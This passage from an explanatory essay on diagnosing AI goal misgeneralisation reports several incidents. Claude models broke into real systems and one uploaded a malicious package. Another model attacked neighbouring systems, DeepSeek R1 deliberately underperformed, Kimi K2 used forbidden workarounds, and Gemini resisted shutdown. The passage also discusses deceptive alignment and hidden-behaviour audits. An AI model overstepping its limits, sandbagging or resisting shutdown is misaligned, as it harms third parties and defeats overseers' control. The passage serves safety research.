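A more hopeful objection is that all these failures come from a lack of ability, so better models will avoid them. This is largely right for failures caused by wrong beliefs. A more capable pharmacy model would identify 100 records as too few, use information about similar medicines, and request more data. But it cannot correct every error, because its own choices may keep contrary evidence from reaching it, as happened with the agent that always agreed with users.

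When a model knowingly accepts rare disasters, greater capability helps only if it changes the model's options. A more accurate estimate of the one-in-2,000 rate just makes the model more certain that it should skip the check. But if a faster model could check a prescription at a loss of 0.4 instead of 1, checking would have a lower expected loss than skipping, which has an expected loss of 0.5. The model would then prevent the five disasters without any change in its objective.

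When a model's objective is wrong, greater capability may make its behaviour worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned components, one that predicts the outcomes of its actions and one that scores those outcomes. Better predictions should reduce clumsy errors, but if the scores are systematically biased, better predictions also make the agent more effective at pursuing the wrong goal. The cleaning robot, for example, cleaned only because it did not know where dust goes, and it stopped once it learned.

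A smarter model will probably understand what its developers meant, but its objective determines what it does with that understanding. In the restaurant-booking story, the assistant knows that Alice prefers a video call. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish between a model that adopts the training objective as its own and one that merely includes it among its beliefs about the world. Greater capability makes both kinds of model more likely to know what the developers meant, but it does not by itself make that the model's objective. Training on more varied situations may do so, as it seems to have done when a few coins appeared in unusual places.

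## Telling a faulty objective from a faulty policy, and what corrects each

The pharmacy model would resume its checks if it had better records, but the cleaning robot stopped cleaning when its knowledge improved. Developers who catch a model doing harm therefore need to know whether the fault lies in its objective or in how it turns that objective into a policy, and they can rarely tell from a single act.

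### Why one act is not enough

A check has a loss of 1, so the pharmacy model skips it whenever

p × D < 1

where p is the model's estimate of how often medicines interact dangerously and D is the loss it gives to a missed interaction. If its records contain no interactions, p is 0 and it skips the check even with the intended loss of 1,000. If it knows that the true rate is one in 500 but D is only 400, the product is 0.8 and it also skips. A pharmacist who sees one skipped check can't tell which of these happened, and watching more skipped checks under the same conditions won't help.

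The forum post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* uses the term "model forensics" for finding out why a model did something harmful. It calls a bad action misalignment if the AI knew that the action violated the user's intent and went ahead, and a mistake if the AI caused harm without realising it. The distinction affects how to respond, because a simple filter on destructive commands should be enough for a confused model, while a model trying to escape oversight will look for a way round the filter.

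However, this distinction is different from the one between objective and policy. The CoinRun agent had learned the wrong goal, but it had no representation of anyone wanting the coin, so its failure counts as a mistake under these definitions.

The post reviews ten cases of alarming behaviour for which investigators found a more innocent explanation. In one, the language model DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly on a mathematics test after reading a document about what would happen if it scored too well. It had often taken the document as an instruction to underperform. The cases were chosen to make a point, so they don't show what share of alarms are false.

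### Deception and confusion

Young (2025), in *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion*, proposes a formal test for the related distinction between deception and confusion. Young uses "confusion" to mean a goal that has drifted from the intended one, not faulty inference from the evidence. Young imagines two AI gardeners whose owners want native plants in a natural arrangement. One gardener's idea of beauty has drifted, so it plants imported tulips in hexagons and cheerfully explains why. The other wants to save effort. It plants native flowers when its owner visits and replaces them with grass afterwards.

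Let H be the human's intended goal, A the agent's actual goal, B its behaviour, and O a variable that is 1 when somebody is observing and 0 otherwise. The mutual information I(X; Y) measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Goal drift means that I(H; A) is far below the entropy of H, which is the most it could be. Deceptive alignment means that

I(A; B | O = 1) ≪ I(A; B | O = 0)

so the agent's behaviour reveals much less about its goal when somebody is watching.

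The formula for drift is flawed because mutual information measures dependence, not agreement. Suppose half of all owners want natural gardens, half want formal ones, and an agent always adopts the opposite of its owner's goal. The owner's goal then determines the agent's goal exactly, so I(H; A) is one bit, the maximum, and the formula shows no drift. The measures also need a range of agents or goals, because a goal that never varies has no entropy, so they cannot be used to diagnose a single act by one model.

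Young acknowledges that nobody can observe an AI's goals directly, and proposes a small experiment but reports no results. An agent would earn rewards for ordinary items when a signal marks an evaluation, and higher rewards for secret items when it doesn't. The agent could learn to respond to that signal, and so satisfy the formula for deception, without representing anybody's beliefs. The practical advice to vary whether the model appears to be observed, and see whether its behaviour changes, is sounder. But the pharmacy model would pass this test, since it skips the check whether or not anyone is watching. Its actual fault is a false belief about the world, and the formulas have no term for that.

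### Supplying the missing facts

If the pharmacy model skips checks because its records contain no drug interactions, giving it 10,000 records that include 20 interactions should make it resume checking. If its risk estimate reflects the new records and it still skips checks, its objective or its search is probably at fault.

Testing the model with several rates is more informative than testing it with one. Developers could tell it that the rate is one in 200, then one in 400, one in 1,000 and so on, and note where it stops checking. If it stops at one in 400, it treats a missed interaction as about 400 times as bad as a check, which the developers can compare with the 1,000 they intended. This works only if the model believes the rates it is told.

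In 2026, Anthropic ran tests of this kind after four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Researchers replayed three of the transcripts from chosen points, edited what the model saw, and counted how often it continued.

During an exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's. In unedited replays, it took some action against the company's site 69% of the time. Adding a registration record that showed a long-established business barely changed the rate, to 67%, which makes sense because the model already described the site as real. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining actions were reading pages and data. A firm note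 from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

The model was therefore missing a fact about permission. This suggests that it acted on a false belief, but its objective may also have been faulty. It raised the question of authorisation in only 1.5% of replays, and a model that gave enough weight to the harm of breaking into a stranger's system would have asked. An operator's note is also an instruction, so a model that simply followed the latest instruction would have stopped too.

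Claude Mythos 5 is a harder case. It uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while describing the internet as a simulation. When researchers added signs that the repository was real, just before the model committed to this plan, the share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of replays.

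The weaker evidence is more informative about the objective, as a small calculation shows. Suppose that continuing is worth b to the model and that harming a real system has a loss of D. If the model thinks the system is real with probability p, it continues when p × D is less than b. Stopping at p = 1 shows only that D is greater than b, which is a very low standard. Continuing at p = 0.5 would show that D is less than 2b, meaning the model gives harming strangers less than twice the weight of finishing an exercise.

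The calculation assumes that the model believes what it writes about its situation, but there are reasons to doubt this. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the outputs from the incident one at a time, judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had described only 1% of them that way. It also admitted to possible harm in 27% of answers when told the answer was private, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. If the drive to finish a task distorts how a model reads evidence, its objective is causing its false beliefs, and correcting one belief may only lead it to another convenient one.

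Some of the behaviour may not come from a stable objective. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. A belief about the rules or a preference for obeying them should not fade that quickly, so this looks more like momentum, a tendency to continue whatever the model has been doing.

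In another incident, an internal research model's instructions gave it no option to end an impossible task without penalty, and it started attacking neighbouring systems after its target had shut down. When researchers added that option, the model used it in every replay within four turns of finding the target gone. These results are limited because the replays began partway through, so a model's earlier steps may have influenced it, and because other language models graded most of the outputs.

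Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* used a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes resisted shutdown in a scenario from Palisade Research. The resistance stopped when the prompt made clear that complying with shutdown took priority over the task. This is good evidence against an overriding drive to survive. It is weaker evidence against a mild preference for finishing the task, because the clearer instruction may have outweighed that preference rather than corrected a misunderstanding.

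### Pulling candidate goals apart

To identify a wrong objective, investigators need not only facts but also situations in which the candidate goals would lead to different actions. The more the predictions differ, the more informative each result is. If an outcome has a probability of 0.9 under one explanation and 0.2 under another, observing it multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 4.5. Three independent experiments with the same result multiply them by about 91. Running one prompt three times is much less informative, because any flaw in the prompt affects all three runs.

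For a post on model forensics, Aditya and Gerson asked the language model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors. A legal file showed that the company's main client used its product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. The model disclosed the problem in 65% of runs, and never when the file contained nothing worrying. Removing the ethical content reduced the rate to 35%, a drop about three times as large as that from any other single change. Only a combination of changes brought the rate to about 3%.

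They then varied who would receive the email. The model disclosed the problem to the company's board in 88% of runs, but to a reporter in 29%, a regulator in 23% and a landlord in 11%. A model driven only by ethics would have disclosed more evenly, and one whose goal was public accountability would have favoured the reporter and the regulator. The recipient's financial stake seems to matter as well.

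In one of their results, replacing Myanmar with Sweden made no difference by default but lowered the rate once other motives were removed. If a model acts whenever it has either of two reasons, removing one at a time changes nothing, and an investigator might wrongly conclude that neither matters.

The warning-shot post describes a case where the model's faulty objective seems to be avoiding effort. Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to a code library and save its work, but the library's many existing faults blocked the save. In 13% of runs, the model found a workaround that its instructions ruled out. This rate fell smoothly as the researchers removed faults, as expected if the model was avoiding effort. When asked about the situation in the third person, the model never advised leaving the faults in place, as it sometimes should have if it mistakenly thought they should stay.

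*Model Incrimination*, the 2026 paper behind this case, also looked for signs that the model knew its user would disapprove. The model could choose how widely a reviewer would look, and a narrow review would have missed the workaround, but it never used this choice to hide what it had done. This is only weak evidence that it didn't know its user would disapprove, because it may have recognised a test, misunderstood the choice, or been unwilling to go as far as a cover-up. The paper covers six such environments. Since nobody knows the true cause of a model's behaviour, it relies on agreement between independent experiments.

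### Looking inside the network

If an experimenter could find the pharmacy model's estimate of the interaction rate in its internal activity, they could raise that estimate directly, without relying on the model to believe its prompt. If the model then resumed its checks, its objective must still count missed interactions. The Sokoban and rhyme experiments show that such interventions can work on plans, but nobody has yet isolated an objective in a large language model as cleanly.

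Anthropic tried to read Mythos 5's beliefs with a tool that turns a network's activity into written descriptions. The model had explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 points in the incident. At 44 of those points, the tool's descriptions indicated that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as only weakly suggestive, because the tool can produce false descriptions. In separate Anthropic work, AI agents predicted how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's internal activity did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

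Another method starts from a known change in behaviour. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes earlier work at OpenAI in which researchers split a network's activity into many separate features. They compared a model before and after harmful fine-tuning and selected the features whose activity had changed most. This can show where to look, but only further experiments can settle whether such a feature works as a goal, a belief or a habit.

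All these methods are hard to judge because few cases have known answers. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret geopolitical loyalties, and trained them not to disclose the behaviour when asked. Investigators can check their conclusions against the implanted behaviours, though these may be easier or harder to find than behaviours that arose by accident.

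### Weighing the worst cases more heavily

Suppose the tests show that the pharmacy model knows the true rate, one in 2,000, and still skips the check. If the developers find this unacceptable, they can raise the loss for a missed interaction, or they can replace the average with a tail criterion, which is the mean loss in the worst fraction α of cases:

T(a) = E[loss of a, given that the case is among the worst α]

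Let α be 1%. Dangerous interactions make up 0.05% of all cases, so they make up 5% of the worst 1%. Skipping therefore has a tail loss of 0.05 × 1,000 = 50. Checking always has a loss of 1, so the model checks. With only two outcomes, the criterion has the same effect as multiplying the loss of a disaster by 100, so it would allow skipping only if the rate of dangerous interactions were below one in 100,000.

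A tail criterion can also account for disasters that happen together, if it covers the total loss over many cases. With 10,000 prescriptions and independent interactions, skipping causes an average of about 12 disasters in the worst 1% of outcomes, for a total loss of nearly 12,000. The corrupted database example has the same average loss across all outcomes, but its tail loss is 0.05 × 10,000,000 = 500,000.

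None of this helps a model whose data contains no examples of the danger. If all 100 records are clean, the worst 1% is clean too, so the estimated tail loss of skipping is 0 and the model still skips.

### Allowing for what the records don't show

A model can protect itself against small samples by using the highest rate that its records make plausible. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper confidence bound of

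p_U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

After 100 clean cases the bound is close to 3%. Skipping could then have an expected loss of nearly 30, so the model checks. (Many algorithms for bandit problems use the opposite bound and treat each untested machine as if it might pay well, which makes them explore.)

This caution causes delay, because the model may skip only when p_U × 1,000 falls below 1, which takes about 3,000 clean cases. If the true rate is one in 500, the chance of that many clean cases is about 0.25%, whereas a model that relies on its average after 100 records wrongly skips 82% of the time. But if the true rate is one in 2,000, so that skipping has the lower expected loss, the chance that the first 3,000 cases are all clean is only 22%, and the model will usually keep checking for much longer than it needs to. Combining the bound with the 1% tail criterion raises the requirement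 to about 300,000 clean cases.

The bound assumes the records are independent and that future cases will resemble them. The model also has to keep learning while being careful. Checking a prescription shows whether the medicines interact, so the pharmacy model continues to collect evidence. But an agent that avoids an option completely may never find out that the option is safe.

### Training against the largest regret

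Caution at run time cannot help a model whose training left it with the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose changing what outer training optimises. They consider an environment with many levels, such as mazes. V(π; θ) is the expected reward of policy π in level θ under the true goal, and the policy's regret in that level is

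G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. In a C-distinguishing level, some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible performance on the true goal. Distinguishing levels make up a fraction α of the levels in training and a larger fraction β in deployment. The remaining levels are non-distinguishing.

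Ordinary training searches for the policy with the highest average reward over the training levels, but in practice settles for one within some ε of the highest. The first theorem concerns goals whose total reward always lies between 0 and 1. If α is no greater than ε, some policy within ε of the best in training pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment, and falls more than β × C short of the best there under the true goal. A policy that follows the proxy everywhere is close enough to the best in training because it loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average shortfall is at most α. With α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, training could accept a policy that loses more than 0.45 in deployment. The theorem shows that this is possible but doesn't establish how likely it is.

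Minimax-regret training instead looks for the policy that does best against an adversary, who chooses the levels with the highest regret:

min over π of max over Λ of G(π; Λ)

where Λ is a distribution over levels. The second theorem states that any policy within ε of this minimum is also within ε of the best under the true goal in deployment, whatever α and β are. The proof is short. The policy can see which level it is in, so one policy can be optimal in all of them, and the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on every distribution of levels, including the one in deployment. (If the policy can't see the whole level, the guarantee also has to allow for the regret that no single policy can avoid.)

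Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 990 of 1,000 mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner finds it 99% of the time, so it looks almost perfect on average. An adversary would choose only the other ten mazes, where the mouse finds nothing.

The experiments used three small grid worlds. Two resembled the tasks in which Langosco and colleagues' agents learned to run to a corner or to hoard keys. The key world had 3 keys and 10 chests in training, and 10 keys and 3 chests in testing. In the third world, the cheese was usually on a dish. The researchers compared ordinary training on random levels with two adversarial methods. One keeps replaying the levels with the highest estimated regret, and the other, ACCEL, also creates new levels by slightly editing those.

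Agents given ordinary training pursued the proxy unless about 10% of training levels were distinguishing in the corner and key worlds, or about 1% in the dish world. In the corner world, agents trained with any of the adversarial methods generalised correctly at 1%. Agents trained with ACCEL did so in all three worlds even when only one training level in 100,000 was distinguishing, if ACCEL used exact regrets calculated by a program that solved each level.

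Exact regrets are rarely available, so the practical version estimates the best possible reward in a level from the highest reward the agent has obtained there. In the key world, agents seldom reached a high reward by chance, so the estimates were biased, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. The adversary must also be able to find or create the revealing levels. When training contained none, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could introduce some.

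Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that developers can train the model in distinguishing levels once these turn up, and that the reward in those levels correctly favours the true goal. The second assumption is hard to meet, because developers are most likely to have overlooked unusual situations when they wrote the reward. If the reward is wrong in such a level, an adversary may keep selecting that level and train the wrong behaviour more strongly.

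### Limited optimisation and asking for help

A quantiliser avoids always taking the option with the highest estimated value. It starts from a base distribution of actions, such as what staff usually do, ranks the actions by estimated value, and picks at random from the top fraction q. No action then becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so for any harm that is never negative

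expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution

The complaints agent wrongly gave its highest estimate to closing complaints unread, which staff did once in 1,000 cases. With q = 10%, it would close 1% of complaints unread instead of all of them, for an average reward of 0.94 instead of −5. This protection assumes that ordinary behaviour is safe enough for a tenfold increase in its harms to be tolerable. The tenfold factor also compounds over separate choices, so three in a row with q = 10% could make a harmful sequence 1,000 times as likely.

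Asking for help is worthwhile when the expected benefit of knowing the answer exceeds the cost c of asking:

min over a of E[loss(a)] − E[min over a of loss(a)] > c

If the spam filter delivers an email with a 0.9 probability of being spam, its expected loss is 0.9. If somebody tells it the answer, its loss is 0, so it should ask whenever asking adds a loss of less than 0.9. If it wrongly puts the probability at 0.999, its expected loss from deleting the email is only 0.02, and it will seldom ask. The rule therefore assumes that the model estimates its uncertainty accurately and that the person it asks knows the answer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention work by Trinh and others on agents that ask an expert when they detect an unfamiliar situation. This approach relies less on the agent's own estimate of the stakes.

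### When the internal objective is wrong

Suppose the pharmacy model's internal objective counts only time, so a missed interaction has a loss of 0. The worst 1% of skipped checks then score the same as the rest. Using an upper bound on the rate of interactions makes no difference, because the model multiplies that rate by zero. No answer from a pharmacist could change the model's choice, so asking would not reduce its expected loss. A quantiliser would limit the damage, since if staff skip 1% of checks, a model with q = 10% would skip 10% of all checks, though its objective would still favour skipping every one.

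A separate detector that calls in a pharmacist whenever a prescription looks unusual could prevent some of the harm, again without changing the model's objective. Changing the objective requires further training or direct editing of the network. Anthropic found that adding alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced a model's biased reasoning on a test it had not trained on. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so their 30% rate is hard to interpret.

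Minimax-regret training can correct a wrong objective because the adversary would keep presenting dangerous prescriptions until outer training changed the weights. But it guarantees only behaviour, and only in levels the adversary can produce. A deceptively aligned model would also have low regret in all of those levels. If the model can recognise that training is over, the guarantee does not cover deployment, because the adversary could not produce that level.
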